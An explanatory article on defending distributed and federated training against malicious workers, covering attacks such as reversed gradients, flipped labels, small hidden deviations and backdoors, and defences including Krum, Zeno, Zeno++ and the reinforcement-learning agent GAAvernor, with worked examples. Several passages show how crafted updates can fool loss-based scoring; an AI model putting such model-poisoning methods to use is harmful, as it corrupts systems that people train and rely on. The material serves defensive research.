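# Finding malicious workers in distributed training with loss-based suspicion scores and reinforcement learning

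## Distributed training and the problem of malicious workers

Distributed training splits the work of training one machine-learning model among many computers, called workers. In the most common form, data parallelism, each worker holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the data. A server collects the workers' results and uses them to update the shared model. This makes it feasible to train large models, but the server has to act on results that it did not compute and cannot check without a lot of extra computation. A worker can return a wrong result because a bit flipped in its memory, because its software has a bug, or because somebody has taken it over. Computer scientists call such arbitrary misbehaviour a Byzantine failure. *Byzantine Fault Tolerance in Distributed Machine Learning* (Bouhata, Moumen and colleagues, 2022) explains that the term covers both deliberate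 attacks and temporary malfunctions. A malicious (or Byzantine) worker is therefore one that may send anything, for whatever reason.

### One round of training

A model is a long list of numbers called parameters. Training adjusts them to lower the loss, which measures how wrong the model's predictions are on a set of data. The gradient of the loss points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so a small step the opposite way lowers it.

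Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, set out the standard round. The server sends the current parameters x to all n workers. Each worker draws a sample of data, estimates the gradient on it and returns the resulting vector, which is its update. The server then puts the n updates through an aggregation rule F, a function that turns them into a single vector, and takes a step of size γ against it:

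x_new = x − γ · F(V₁, …, Vₙ)

F is usually the average. Honest workers' results differ slightly because each used a different sample, and averaging cancels much of that noise.

Federated learning is distributed training in which the training data never leave their owners. Phones, banks or hospitals train the model on their own data, usually for several steps, and send the server only the net change in the parameters (a pseudo-gradient). The drawback is uneven data, meaning data whose distribution differs from worker to worker. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives hospitals as an example. People with different diseases choose different hospitals, so two honest hospitals can compute quite different updates from sound records.

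### How one false gradient moves the average

In a small example, a model has one parameter, currently at 2, and is trained with a step size of 0.1 and five workers. Four workers are honest and send gradients of 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.4, which average 1.0. If the fifth also sent 1.0, the parameter would move from 2 to 1.9. If the fifth is malicious and wants the average to be −10, it can send −54, because (4.0 − 54)/5 = −10. The parameter then moves from 2 to 3, which is ten times as far and in the wrong direction.

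The trick works for any target and any number of parameters. Blanchard and colleagues proved it for every rule that adds up the updates with fixed non-zero weights λ. To make the result exactly U, worker n sends (U − Σλᵢ·Vᵢ)/λₙ, where the sum runs over the other workers' updates Vᵢ. The attacker must know those updates, which the theory assumes as a worst case. An attacker without that knowledge cannot hit a chosen target but can still ruin the step by sending a large enough number.

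The server could set λₙ to zero, but it would have to know which worker is malicious, as Blanchard and colleagues note in passing. Much of the later research is about identifying that worker. A worker's credit is the share of the aggregate that a rule gives to its update. Averaging gives every worker the same credit.

Federated-learning platforms have been slow to adopt defences against malicious updates. All 14 platforms that Chen, Zhao and colleagues list offer plain averaging, but only three list any rule designed to withstand such updates.

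### Rules that compare updates with one another

The obvious fix is to limit the influence of outliers, for example by using the coordinate-wise median, which *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analysed. For each parameter, the server sorts the workers' values and takes the middle one. If the values are −54, 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.4, the result is 0.9, close to the honest workers' average.

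The geometric median works on whole vectors and is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. The average minimizes the total squared distance instead, which is why one remote point can move it so far. In *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Chen, Su and Xu (2017) had the server divide the gradients into batches, average each batch and take the geometric median of the batch averages. They proved that training still converges with any share of malicious workers below one half, provided the server uses enough batches. In one dimension the geometric median is the ordinary median, so the example again gives 0.9.

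Krum, the rule of Blanchard and colleagues, selects one of the updates the server receives. It assumes that at most f of the n workers are malicious. For each update, the server adds up the squared distances to the n − f − 2 nearest others, then selects the update with the lowest sum. With five workers and f = 1, each sum covers the two nearest neighbours. The sum for 0.9 is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, the lowest of the five, while the sum for −54 is about 6,000. Krum counts only near neighbours because, if the sums covered all updates, several malicious workers could send distant vectors to shift the centre of the whole group, and another could send that centre and be selected. Krum's guarantee holds when 2f + 2 < n, so the malicious share must again be a little under half.

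Now let three of the five workers be malicious and all send −1, while the two honest ones send 0.9 and 1.0.

- The middle value of −1, −1, −1, 0.9 and 1.0 is −1, so the median gives the attackers what they want.
- The geometric median is also −1, and would be in any number of dimensions. Moving away from −1 by some distance adds that distance three times over and can save it at most twice.
- In Krum, each of the three identical updates has two neighbours at distance zero. Its score is zero, and no honest update can beat that.

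A more sophisticated way of comparing the numbers would not solve this problem. The server would receive the same five numbers if three honest workers had sent −1 and two malicious ones had sent 0.9 and 1.0. A rule that uses only the numbers must return the same answer in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them. *Robust Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) states the general result that no algorithm can give a meaningful guarantee when all the data sit with the workers and half or more of the workers are malicious.

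Uneven data lower that limit. Allouah and colleagues measured unevenness with two numbers, G and B, such that the average squared distance of the honest gradients from their mean g is at most G² + B²·‖g‖². The tolerable share of malicious workers is then below 1/(2 + B²), which is the usual half when B = 0 and a third when B = 1. Even below this limit, for a standard class of well-behaved losses, the error has a minimum proportional to G²·f/(n − (2 + B²)f), where f of the n workers are malicious. With ten workers and B = 1, going from two malicious workers to three raises that minimum sixfold. These are worst cases, but even in everyday training, an honest worker with unusual data looks like an outlier. In *ByzFL*, which presents a software library for testing such rules, González, Guerraoui and colleagues (2025) warn that robust rules can discard that worker's update by mistake.

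### The standard attacks

Researchers test defences against a fairly stable set of attacks:

- Random noise: the worker sends random numbers, usually drawn from a bell curve, in place of a gradient.
- Reversed gradients: the worker flips the sign of its update, so that the server's step tends to raise the loss.
- Flipped labels: the worker follows the protocol but trains on false labels, for instance with class k of ten, numbered from 0, relabelled as 9 − k.
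- Small deviations hidden in normal variation: colluding workers estimate the mean and spread of the honest updates and send the mean shifted by a modest multiple of the spread (the best-known version has the name "A Little Is Enough").
- Targeted attacks: the worker steers the model towards wrong behaviour on chosen inputs, such as images that carry a particular mark, and leaves overall accuracy almost intact; a backdoor is one kind.

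These attacks differ in how visible they are. Reversed gradients are relatively easy to catch with checks on size or direction, according to *From Centralized to Decentralized Federated Learning* (2025), whereas flipped labels can produce gradients of normal size and variance. Small deviations are designed to pass such checks. Yin and colleagues noted in 2018 that moderate false values from a few machines are hard to detect and can still greatly reduce performance. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (2026) still tests against reversed gradients and small deviations, and adds a mimic attack, in which all malicious workers copy the update of one honest worker. Checking each update separately cannot detect this attack, because the copied update is genuine.

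Chen, Zhao and colleagues argue that a realistic share of malicious workers in federated learning is 1% to 10%, because an attacker must break into devices one by one, and that experiments with 20% to 50% overstate the danger. That seems right for phones but is less convincing for an open network that anyone may join. One person can register as many workers there as they can afford to run, so a malicious majority is worth planning for.

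### Testing updates on data the server holds

To get past the majority limit, the server needs evidence that does not come from the workers. It can keep some data of its own, called a scoring set, then apply each update to a copy of the model and measure the loss on that data before and after. If the scoring set is good enough, the three workers that sent −1 will fail this test, and their number won't help them. *Zeno* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) uses this idea to rank workers by how much their updates lower the loss, and in theory it needs only one honest worker.

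Loss-based scoring therefore depends on the scoring set, which has to resemble the data on which the model is supposed to do well. In federated learning the server may have no such data, because federated learning is designed to keep data off the server. The scoring set also has to be large enough that chance differences between samples don't hide the differences between workers.

A score does not determine how much credit each worker should get. One can fix a formula in advance or let a program learn one by reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error. The program, called an agent, observes a state, which describes the current situation and might include the updates received and the current loss. It chooses an action, such as a set of credits for the n workers, and then receives a reward, a number that rates the outcome, such as the fall in loss on the scoring set. The agent's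 policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state, and training changes the policy to increase the total reward over many rounds. The agent does not need to be told which workers are malicious. GAAvernor, for instance, uses such an agent to learn how much to trust each worker. However, because the reward measures the model's progress, an agent can earn a high reward without sorting the workers correctly.

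### Three goals and how to measure them

The usual goal is a good final model. Taking the median of the workers' updates serves this goal without identifying who sent the bad ones. Krum may even select a malicious worker's update and still work, because its proof only requires the chosen vector to be close enough to the true gradient. The natural measure for this goal is the final model's accuracy.

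Ranking the workers correctly in one round requires more, because every malicious update must score below every honest one, including those from honest workers with unusual data. Even a correct ranking doesn't show where to draw the line between the two groups, or how the workers will behave in the next round. Xie and colleagues allow different workers to be faulty in different rounds, and under that assumption there may be no fixed set of malicious workers to find.

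Lasting identification means deciding that a particular worker is malicious and excluding it, or at least permanently cutting its credit. *Detection and Mitigation of Byzantine Attacks in Distributed Training* (Konstantinidis, Vaswani and Ramamoorthy, 2022) does this by giving the same task to several workers and looking for disagreement. If at most q workers are malicious, any worker that disagrees with more than q others must be malicious. Against weaker attackers, where the set of malicious workers changed only every few rounds, a variant of the method found all of them within about five rounds. However, the method multiplies the amount of computation, and it does not carry over to federated learning because it needs a server that owns the data and assigns the tasks.

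Precision and recall measure how well a method identifies malicious workers. Precision is the share of flagged workers that are malicious, and recall is the share of malicious workers that the method flags. If three of ten workers are malicious and a detector flags four workers, two of them correctly, its precision is 2/4, or 50%, and its recall is 2/3, or 67%.

That result should be compared with the chance level, which is what blind guessing would achieve. Four workers picked at random will include 1.2 malicious ones on average. This gives a precision of 30%, equal to the share of workers who are malicious, and a recall of 40%, equal to the share of workers flagged. The detector beats both figures. But 70 of the 210 ways to pick four workers from ten include at least two of the three malicious ones, so a blind guess does at least as well a third of the time, and a single round is weak evidence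 that the detector works. A ranking should be compared with a shuffled list. There are 21 pairs of one malicious and one honest worker, and a random order gets half of them right on average.

The precision expected by chance also rises with the number of attackers. If seven of ten workers are malicious, flagging workers at random gives a precision of 70%, and flagging every worker gives the same precision with a recall of 100%.

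## Zeno: ranking workers by how far their updates lower the loss

Zeno, a method by Xie and colleagues, applies the loss test in a simple form. In every round, the server ignores the b workers with the lowest scores and averages the updates of the rest, so each of the n workers gets a credit of either zero or 1/(n − b). Zeno carries nothing over between rounds, so being dropped in one round does not count against a worker in the next.

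### The score and its parts

For an update u, the current parameters x and a step size γ, the score is

score(u) = f_r(x) − f_r(x − γu) − ρ‖u‖²

Here f_r is the average loss on n_r data samples that the server draws for this round. The first term is the loss before the update, and the second is the loss after a step that uses this update alone. Their difference is the loss-decrease score. The last term is a penalty, the squared length of the update times a small weight ρ. Xie and colleagues justify the penalty by arguing that a short bad update does less harm and is easier for the honest updates to cancel. Since f_r(x) is the same for every worker, it doesn't affect the ranking, but including it makes a score positive only when the loss falls by more than the penalty.

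For a short step there is a simpler form. Moving the parameters by −γu changes the loss by roughly the inner product of that movement with the gradient:

f_r(x − γu) ≈ f_r(x) − γ⟨∇f_r(x), u⟩

Putting this into the score gives

score(u) ≈ γ⟨∇f_r(x), u⟩ − ρ‖u‖²

The inner product multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. It is positive when the angle between them is less than 90 degrees. So Zeno in effect compares each update with the gradient that the server would compute from its own samples. The approximation is poor for very long updates because it leaves out the curvature of the loss, whose effect grows with the square of the update's length.

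The simpler form also shows that ρ should be smaller than γ. If a worker sends exactly the scoring gradient g, its score is about (γ − ρ)‖g‖², which is negative when ρ exceeds γ. The worker then ranks below one that sends a zero vector. The main experiments used ρ = 0.0005 with γ at 0.1 or 0.05, so the penalty was a minor correction. In an early version of the paper, Xie and colleagues found that Zeno can fail when ρ is too large and many workers are malicious.

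### One round in numbers

Once the workers have returned their updates, the server takes these steps:

1. It draws n_r fresh samples.
2. It computes every worker's score on these samples and sorts the workers.
3. It drops the b lowest, averages the remaining n − b updates and takes a step against the average.

Suppose the model has a single parameter, x = 2, and the loss is x²/2, so the true gradient is also 2. Let γ = 0.1, ρ = 0.0005 and b = 2, and assume for now that the scoring samples give the exact loss. The loss before the step is 2. Five workers send the updates in the first column.

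| Update | Parameter after the step | Loss after the step | Fall in loss | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.620 | 0.380 | 0.002 | 0.378 |
| 1.5 | 1.85 | 1.711 | 0.289 | 0.001 | 0.288 |
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | 2.20 | 2.420 | −0.420 | 0.002 | −0.422 |
| −20 | 4.00 | 8.000 | −6.000 | 0.200 | −6.200 |

The server drops −2 and −20 and averages 2, 1.5 and 0 to get 1.17, which moves the parameter from 2 to 1.88. A plain average of all five updates would be −3.7 and would move the parameter up to 2.37. The median would be 0 and would leave the parameter at 2.

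Zeno keeps the update of 0 even though it is useless. Without it, the average would be 1.75 and the parameter would reach 1.825, so including it shortens the step by a third but doesn't reverse its direction. Training can tolerate this, which is why Xie and colleagues speak of harmless updates rather than honest ones. The worker that sent 0 gets the same score whether it is malicious and trying to slow the training down, or honest and has a batch of data on which the model already does well.

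If that worker is malicious, there are three malicious workers and b = 2 was too low, because Zeno's guarantee requires b to be at least q, the number of malicious workers. A higher b is safer in this respect, but it can force the server to drop honest workers. Suppose the worker that sent 0 is honest, so that q = 2, and the server uses b = 3. It must then drop at least one honest worker, and here it drops the one that sent 0. In general, the server drops at least b − q honest workers in every round, and more if it keeps a malicious one. If every dropped worker is counted as a suspect, precision can't exceed q/b, however good the score is.

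### Why the server draws its samples last

An attacker that knew the scoring samples could send an update that lowers the loss on those samples but raises it elsewhere. Suppose a model has two parameters, its true gradient is (1, 1), and the samples give a scoring gradient of (3, 1). An honest worker sends (1, 1), whose inner product with the scoring gradient is 4. An attacker sends (3, −4), whose inner product with it is 9 − 4 = 5. With γ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.0005, the attacker's approximate score is 0.488, and the honest worker's is 0.399. But the inner product of (3, −4) with the true gradient is −1, so applying the attacker's update with a small step size raises the true loss.

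Zeno blocks this attack by drawing new samples in every round after the updates have arrived, so workers must submit their updates before anyone knows which samples will be used. Xie and colleagues conclude that the malicious updates are statistically independent of f_r. An attacker can still guess, and with only four scoring samples a guess will sometimes succeed, but the late draw prevents the attacker from succeeding every time.

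Zeno also assumes that the samples come from the same distribution as the training data, so that f_r equals the true loss on average. This assumption is realistic when an organisation owns the data and outsources the computation.

### The convergence theorem

Theorem 1 bounds the change in the true loss F over one round, where F is the average loss over the whole data distribution. It assumes the following:

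- The scoring loss f_r is right on average.
- The curvature of the loss is at most L and at least μ. A negative μ is allowed, so the theorem covers non-convex models such as neural networks.
- An honest worker's gradient is right on average, with variance at most V and mean squared length at most G.
- The server drops at least as many workers as are malicious and keeps at least one (q ≤ b < n).
- The step size is at most 1/L, and ρ = βγ²/2, where β is zero if μ ≥ 0 and at least |μ| otherwise.

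The expected change in F is then at most

−(γ/2)‖∇F(x)‖² + γ(b − q + 1)(n − q)V/(n − b)² + (L + β)γ²G/2

The first term is progress and the other two are error. The proof doesn't require a majority of honest workers because it compares the surviving updates with the honest ones, not with each other. The server ranks all the honest updates, and a malicious update can displace one only by scoring higher, so the update in i-th place overall scores at least as high as the i-th best honest one. The n − b survivors therefore score at least as high, rank by rank, as the n − b best honest updates.

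Corollary 1 adds up T rounds with γ = 1/(L√T). The average squared length of the true gradient is then at most a constant divided by √T, plus

2(b − q + 1)(n − q)V/(n − b)²

The part with √T shrinks to zero as training goes on, at the same rate as in ordinary distributed training, but the other term remains. That term limits how close the theorem can guarantee training will get to a flat point of the loss, where the gradient is zero. Its size depends heavily on b. With 20 workers, 12 of them malicious, it is 0.25V if the server drops 12 updates and 5V if it drops 16. Larger batches on the workers reduce V.

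Corollary 2 allows each worker to hold different data, as long as the server can still sample from all of it, but the guarantee is much weaker. Its remaining error includes 4bG/n, where b is the number of workers the server drops out of n, and G is already an upper limit for the squared length of the true gradient under the same assumptions. Once the server drops a quarter of the workers, this term reaches G, and the bound is no better than what the assumptions already imply. The experiments on such data dropped 9 or 16 of the 20 workers, so this result does not explain their success.

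Xie and colleagues also claim that the convergence rate does not depend on the noise in f_r, and that in theory a single scoring sample is therefore enough. The proof doesn't support this, because it treats the selected updates as fixed and then averages over the samples the server might have drawn, even though the server used those samples to select the updates. Since the server draws the samples after the updates arrive, the samples are independent of the full set of updates but not of the ones it keeps.

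A small case shows that the gap matters. Let the loss of a single sample be (x − z)²/2, where z is 5 or −5 with equal probability. The average loss is x²/2 plus a constant, so at x = 2 the true gradient is again 2. There are two workers, and the server keeps one. The honest worker uses a very large batch and sends 2. The malicious one sends −30, without knowing which sample will come up. With γ = 0.1, ρ = 0 and one scoring sample:

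- If z = −5, the honest update wins and the true loss falls by 0.38.
- If z = 5, the malicious update moves the parameter to 5, where the loss on this one sample is zero. It wins, and the true loss rises by 10.5.

On average the loss rises by about 5, but according to the theorem it should fall by about 0.18. An earlier version of the theorem had an extra error term proportional to V_r, which according to the notation is the variance of the scoring gradient. A term like this seems necessary. The argument about the ranking is sound, but it applies to the true loss only if the server has enough samples for the scores to follow that loss closely.

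### Experiments with 20 workers

The main experiments trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 training and 10,000 test pictures in ten classes. Each of the 20 workers computed its updates on batches of 100 pictures, and the server scored them on only four pictures. Xie and colleagues averaged the results of ten runs of each experiment. They compared Zeno with the mean, the median and Krum, and used the mean without any failures as the reference. Zeno dropped 9 updates when 8 workers were malicious, and 16 when 12 were malicious.

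They published the accuracies as curves without a table of final values, so the outcome is an order of merit more than a set of numbers:

| Test | 8 of 20 malicious | 12 of 20 malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Bit flipping (the gradient changes sign but keeps its length) | Zeno best; the mean also does well | Only Zeno avoids divergence, though it converges more slowly |
| Flipped labels, each worker with different data | Zeno best; Krum much worse | Zeno best, and still makes reasonable progress |

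The mean does well with eight malicious workers, despite having no protection against them, because their updates only partly cancel the honest ones. If 12 workers send g and 8 send −g, the average is 0.2g, a short step in the right direction. With 12 malicious workers, the average is −0.2g, a step in the wrong direction. If the eight had sent −10g instead, the average would have been −3.4g. These failures are therefore mild as long as malicious workers are in the minority, so the runs with 12 are the better test of Zeno.

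With flipped labels and eight malicious workers, increasing the number of scoring samples from 1 to 16 helped only a little, and a single sample still worked. This test covers only one mild failure, so it doesn't show that the general claim about a single sample holds. An attacker that bets on which samples will be drawn, like the one that sent −30, would be harder to defend against.

The early version of the paper includes some tougher attacks, mostly on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. In one, all malicious workers send the same vector, the average of the correct gradients multiplied by a negative number. Krum, which favours identical updates, sometimes diverged even with 8 malicious workers out of 20. Zeno was the only rule that converged in every MNIST experiment with a malicious majority. It did not outperform the other rules in one CIFAR-10 setting, and Xie and colleagues suggested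 tuning n_r and ρ to improve its performance. This tuning is easier in a laboratory, where one can measure test accuracy under attack, than in a live system.

Zeno adds a modest amount of work for the server. With 20 workers and four samples, it needs 21 × 4 = 84 loss evaluations per round, four for the current model and four for each update. Krum needs 190 distances between pairs of updates. If a loss evaluation takes about as much compute as a distance, Zeno needs less compute than Krum, though about four times as much as the median.

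### How many of the dropped workers were malicious

The experiments do not answer this question, and they were not meant to. On their conference slides, Xie and colleagues say the goal is to "converge under attacks/failures, regardless of false negative", where a false negative is a malicious update that the server keeps. They acknowledge in the paper's abstract that suspecting workers is likely to produce false positives, and say this is why they rank workers instead.

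The experimental settings limit the precision Zeno can reach. With 8 malicious workers and 9 dropped, precision is at most 89%, compared with 40% for a random choice. With 12 malicious workers and 16 dropped, it is at most 75%, compared with 60% for a random choice, which would also reach a recall of 80%. In this second setting, Zeno dropped at least four of the eight honest workers in every round. Xie and colleagues also ran training without any failures while Zeno dropped four workers, so precision in that run was necessarily zero.

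*Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) tested Zeno on ten workers, keeping six, with flipped labels as the attack. Zeno trained a good model, but it could not tell the good workers from the bad ones and in effect averaged six workers picked at random. The paper's own defence did even better on CIFAR-10, with an accuracy of 92.4% against an "ideal" 91.7%, but it did not catch any malicious workers either. The paper's explanation is that a moderate number of false labels does little harm because it works like label smoothing, a common technique that deliberately blurs the training labels to make a model generalise better.

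This finding weakens a good part of the evidence for Zeno, since flipped labels are among its main tests, and Zeno could reach high accuracy under that attack even if its ranking were no better than random. Reversed gradients are a fairer test of the ranking because reversed updates do tend to get negative scores, and the good results with 12 malicious workers would be hard to get by dropping 16 workers at random. The four workers left would include 2.4 malicious ones on average, and most training steps would move the model in the wrong direction. So Zeno must have separated the workers to some extent in those runs, although nobody reported how well.

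Later comparisons also found limits in Zeno's final accuracy. In *Shielding Federated Learning* (2022), which proposes a rival method called Robust-FL, Zeno roughly matched training without attackers when malicious workers reversed their updates on MNIST. Its accuracy was 15% to 30% below Robust-FL's with uneven data and half the workers malicious, and 10% to 15% below with 30% or 40% of workers sending small deviations on CIFAR-10. A paper's comparison tends to favour the method it proposes, but both weaknesses are plausible for a loss test. Uneven data make honest updates look bad on the server's samples, and small deviations change the loss too little to detect with a few samples.

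### Zeno++: judging updates one at a time

Zeno waits for all workers before it ranks them, so one slow machine can delay all the others. In asynchronous training, the server changes the model as soon as any update arrives. Updates are often stale, meaning that the worker computed them on an older version of the model. The server also receives updates one at a time, so it has nothing to rank, and a single malicious worker can send many in a row. Xie and colleagues adapted Zeno to this setting as Zeno++ in 2019. It allows workers to be anonymous and sets no limit on how many are malicious or how stale their updates are.

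The server keeps a gradient v that it has computed on its own scoring set. When an update arrives, it does three things:

1. It rescales the update to a vector g of the same length as v.
2. It accepts g if γ⟨v, g⟩ − ρ‖g‖² ≥ −γε, where ε is a small tolerance, and otherwise discards it.
3. If it accepts g, it takes the step x − γg.

The left side of the test is the first-order form of Zeno's score, so the server doesn't have to evaluate the loss separately for every update. The server recomputes v only occasionally, for instance every k steps. In the experiments, it used 128 samples every ten steps, an average of 12.8 per step, while workers used 128 samples for each update.

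Because g and v have the same length, the test comes down to the angle θ between them. Dividing by γ‖v‖² gives

cos θ ≥ ρ/γ − ε/‖v‖²

With the published settings (γ = 0.1, ρ = 0.002, ε = 0.1), the right side is 0.02 − 0.1/‖v‖². When ‖v‖² is 5, the threshold is zero and the server accepts every update within 90 degrees of its own gradient. The test becomes more lenient as v gets shorter, and once ‖v‖² falls below about 0.098, even an exactly reversed update passes. Rescaling limits the damage because the resulting step is then very short. It also stops workers from gaining influence by sending huge numbers.

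In Zeno++, the scoring samples no longer come last, because v is older than the updates it is used to score. The convergence proof accounts for this with an error term V₃, the mean squared difference between the scoring gradient and the true gradient. Zeno's theorem lacks this dependence on the scoring data. Other error terms grow with ε and with the square of k, the age of v.

The theorem has a different weakness. It counts only accepted updates, and it requires ρ to be at least α√γ·V₁/V₂, where V₁ and V₂ are upper and lower limits on squared gradient lengths and α is a free constant. The proof sets γ to 1/(LT) so that the error shrinks like 1/(α√T). But ρ/γ then grows with √T, and for large T the test rejects every update. Shrinking α in proportion to 1/√T would let updates pass, but the error would no longer shrink as T grows. The main evidence for Zeno++ is therefore its experiments.

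The Zeno++ experiments used CIFAR-10 again, with ten workers and random delays. The server set aside 2,500 of the 50,000 training pictures as its scoring set. Malicious workers either multiplied their gradients by −10 or trained on flipped labels. With four workers sending reversed gradients, Zeno++ converged slightly more slowly than unprotected training without an attack. With eight, it converged more slowly still but made reasonable progress, while unprotected training failed. Training on the 2,500 pictures alone did much worse, so Zeno++ was learning from the workers' updates as well as the server's data.

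This time, Xie and colleagues reported the filter's error rate. Zeno++ rejected most of the harmful updates, but also about half of the honest ones. The comparison method, Kardam, which filters out updates that change too abruptly, rejected every malicious update and nearly 99% of the honest ones, so its recall was perfect but its precision was no better than chance. It also trained a worse model than the server could have trained alone.

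In the best case, Zeno++ would catch every malicious update. Suppose it did, and all workers sent equally many updates. With four malicious workers out of ten, seven of every ten updates would fail the test and four of those seven would be malicious, a precision of 57%, against 40% by chance. With eight malicious workers, precision would be 89%, against 80% by chance. Most of the improvement over guessing is in the updates that the server accepts, which in this best case are all honest. A rejection is only weak evidence about the worker who sent the update. There are many false alarms, probably because gradients from small batches are noisy, so two honest ones can easily lie at about a right angle to each other.

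*Secure Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning via Clustering* (2021) later used Zeno++ in a scheme called SHARE, which groups workers into clusters and applies a robust rule to the clusters' combined updates. Under a label-flipping attack on CIFAR-10, Zeno++ matched the accuracy of attack-free training at every cluster size, whereas Krum and a trimmed mean (which discards extreme values before averaging) got worse as the clusters grew. However, when the server rejects a combined update, the rejection doesn't identify which worker was at fault, so honest workers in the cluster lose credit along with malicious ones.

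## Justinian's GAAvernor: an agent that learns how much to trust each worker

Zeno discards its scores after every round, and its user has to guess in advance how many workers to drop. *Justinian's GAAvernor* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) avoids that guess by using a small neural network, called the Gradient Aggregation Agent (GAA), that sets the workers' credits and learns from the results. GAA still needs a scoring set, but fewer than ten samples are enough, and they can come from a source that only resembles the training data. In one experiment, the workers trained on restaurant reviews from ten US states, while the server scored them on a few reviews from a region that none of them covered.

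### States, actions and rewards

GAA treats training as a series of decisions, one per round.

- The state consists of the n updates V₁, …, Vₙ, the current parameters x and the loss f_B(x) on the scoring set B.
- The action is a list of credits α₁, …, αₙ, none of them negative, that add up to one. The server then moves the model to x_new = x − λ·Σαᵢ·Vᵢ, where λ is the step size (γ in Zeno's formulas).
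- The reward is f_B(x) − f_B(x_new), which is the loss-decrease score of the whole mixture.

Limiting the agent to credits makes its task much smaller. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, it chooses 50 numbers per round, whereas an agent that chose the step directly would choose 11 million. But the server can then only take steps that are mixtures of what the workers sent. If all of them send −1, every choice of credits gives −1, so GAA needs at least one honest worker.

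### The training loop

The network is a recurrent unit whose inputs are the current state and the credits it last produced. From these it computes one number zᵢ for each worker. The unit has no hidden layer, so each zᵢ is a weighted sum of the inputs. A softmax then raises e to the power of each zᵢ and divides each result by their sum, which gives new credits that are positive and add up to one.

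Algorithm 1 in the paper works as follows:

1. The server sets the network's weights at random and gives every worker a credit of 1/n.
2. It sets the model's parameters at random.
3. It runs five rounds of training. In each round it mixes the updates according to the credits, takes a step and adds the change in scoring loss to a running total. The network then produces the next credits.
4. It adjusts the network's weights with one step of gradient descent on the total, and carries the last credits over to the next five rounds.
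5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 many times. Then it goes back to step 2 and trains a new model from scratch, but keeps the network and the credits. In the experiments it did this for five models in all.

The published pseudo-code has no line that carries the model over from one block of five rounds to the next. The program presumably does carry it over, because otherwise the model would never get more than five steps from its starting point.

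Within a block, each round counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. If f₀ is the scoring loss at the start and f₁ to f₅ are the losses after each round, the total can be rearranged as

0.10·f₁ + 0.09·f₂ + 0.08·f₃ + 0.07·f₄ + 0.66·f₅ − f₀

The network therefore minimizes a weighted average of the five losses, with about two thirds of the weight on the last. Credits that lower the loss now but raise it three rounds later increase this average. The five losses cover too few rounds to anticipate an attacker that behaves well for a thousand rounds, so the network can only react once the attack has begun.

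### What the agent learns from

Raising worker i's credit by a small amount ε shifts the new parameters by −λεVᵢ. The scoring loss then changes by the inner product of that shift with the scoring gradient, which gives

∂f_B(x_new)/∂αᵢ = −λ⟨∇f_B(x_new), Vᵢ⟩

The reward is a single number for the whole mixture, but its derivative has a separate entry for each worker. Gradient descent gives more weight to workers whose updates point the same way as the scoring gradient.

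Because the credits must add up to one, a worker can only gain at the expense of others. If V̄ is the current mixture Σαⱼ·Vⱼ, passing the derivative back through the softmax gives

∂f_B(x_new)/∂zᵢ = −λαᵢ⟨∇f_B(x_new), Vᵢ − V̄⟩

A worker gains credit when its update is better than the mixture, whether or not the update is good in itself. For the five updates from the Zeno example, with x = 2, a loss of x²/2 and λ = 0.1, equal credits give a mixture of −3.7. The parameter moves to 2.37, and the scoring gradient there is also 2.37. The table shows the push on each zᵢ, which is the derivative with its sign reversed.

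| Update | Push on zᵢ |
|---|---|
| 2 | +0.270 |
| 1.5 | +0.246 |
| 0 | +0.175 |
| −2 | +0.081 |
| −20 | −0.773 |

The worker that sent −2 gains credit even though its update points the wrong way, because −2 is better than the average of −3.7. It starts to lose credit only once the worker that sent −20 has fallen below about 12% of the credit, assuming the other four share the rest equally. Early in training, a worker may therefore have high credit only because another worker is doing more damage.

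Low credit does not prove malice either. In this round, the best possible credits would give everything to the worker that sent 2 and nothing to the one that sent 1.5, although both are honest. Over many rounds, such differences should even out among honest workers with similar data. The curvature of the loss also favours spreading credit among them, since averaging reduces noise, but that effect is proportional to λ² while the main signal is proportional to λ. With a small step size, training therefore does little to make the network treat two honest workers equally.

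Doubling the length of an update doubles the derivative, and GAA neither penalizes length, as Zeno does, nor rescales updates, as Zeno++ does. A malicious worker can therefore gain credit by lengthening an update that points in a useful direction, at least until the steps get so long that they overshoot.

### How far this is reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning relies on trial and error because the agent usually doesn't know how its actions lead to rewards. The server in GAA has both the formula for the step and the scoring loss, so it can calculate how any change in the credits would have altered the reward. The network also returns a single list of credits, without random variation. Step 4 of the algorithm is ordinary gradient descent through a recurrent network, the same method used to train a network to predict the next word.

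The server cannot calculate how the workers will respond. Their next updates depend on the new model and, for malicious workers, on their plans. GAA learns about this only from experience, so the terms "state" and "reward" are fair in that respect. But most of the learning signal comes from differentiating a known function.

In *Federated Learning Can Find Friends That Are Advantageous*, Tupitsa, Horváth and colleagues (2024) describe MeritFed, a later method that needs no agent. It chooses credits from the same set as GAA but solves for them afresh in every round. After receiving the updates, it looks for the credits that minimize the loss on validation data, using mirror descent, a form of gradient descent suited to positive numbers that add up to one. Ten steps per round were enough in their image and text experiments. They also report that the method withstands a malicious majority. MeritFed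 used more data than GAA to choose credits, with 900 validation pictures in the CIFAR-10 experiment, but it had no agent network to train and needed no restarts.

GAA's ability to tolerate a malicious majority seems to come more from its scoring data than from its agent. *FedAA* (2024), a later method that also sets credits by reinforcement learning, cannot handle more than 50% malicious workers under strong attacks such as reversed gradients.

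### Is Zeno a special case?

Pan and colleagues describe Zeno as a special case of GAA in which the workers share one training set and each block has only one round. The two methods are related because GAA's derivative contains nearly the same inner product as the short-step form of Zeno's score, computed at the new model instead of the old one.

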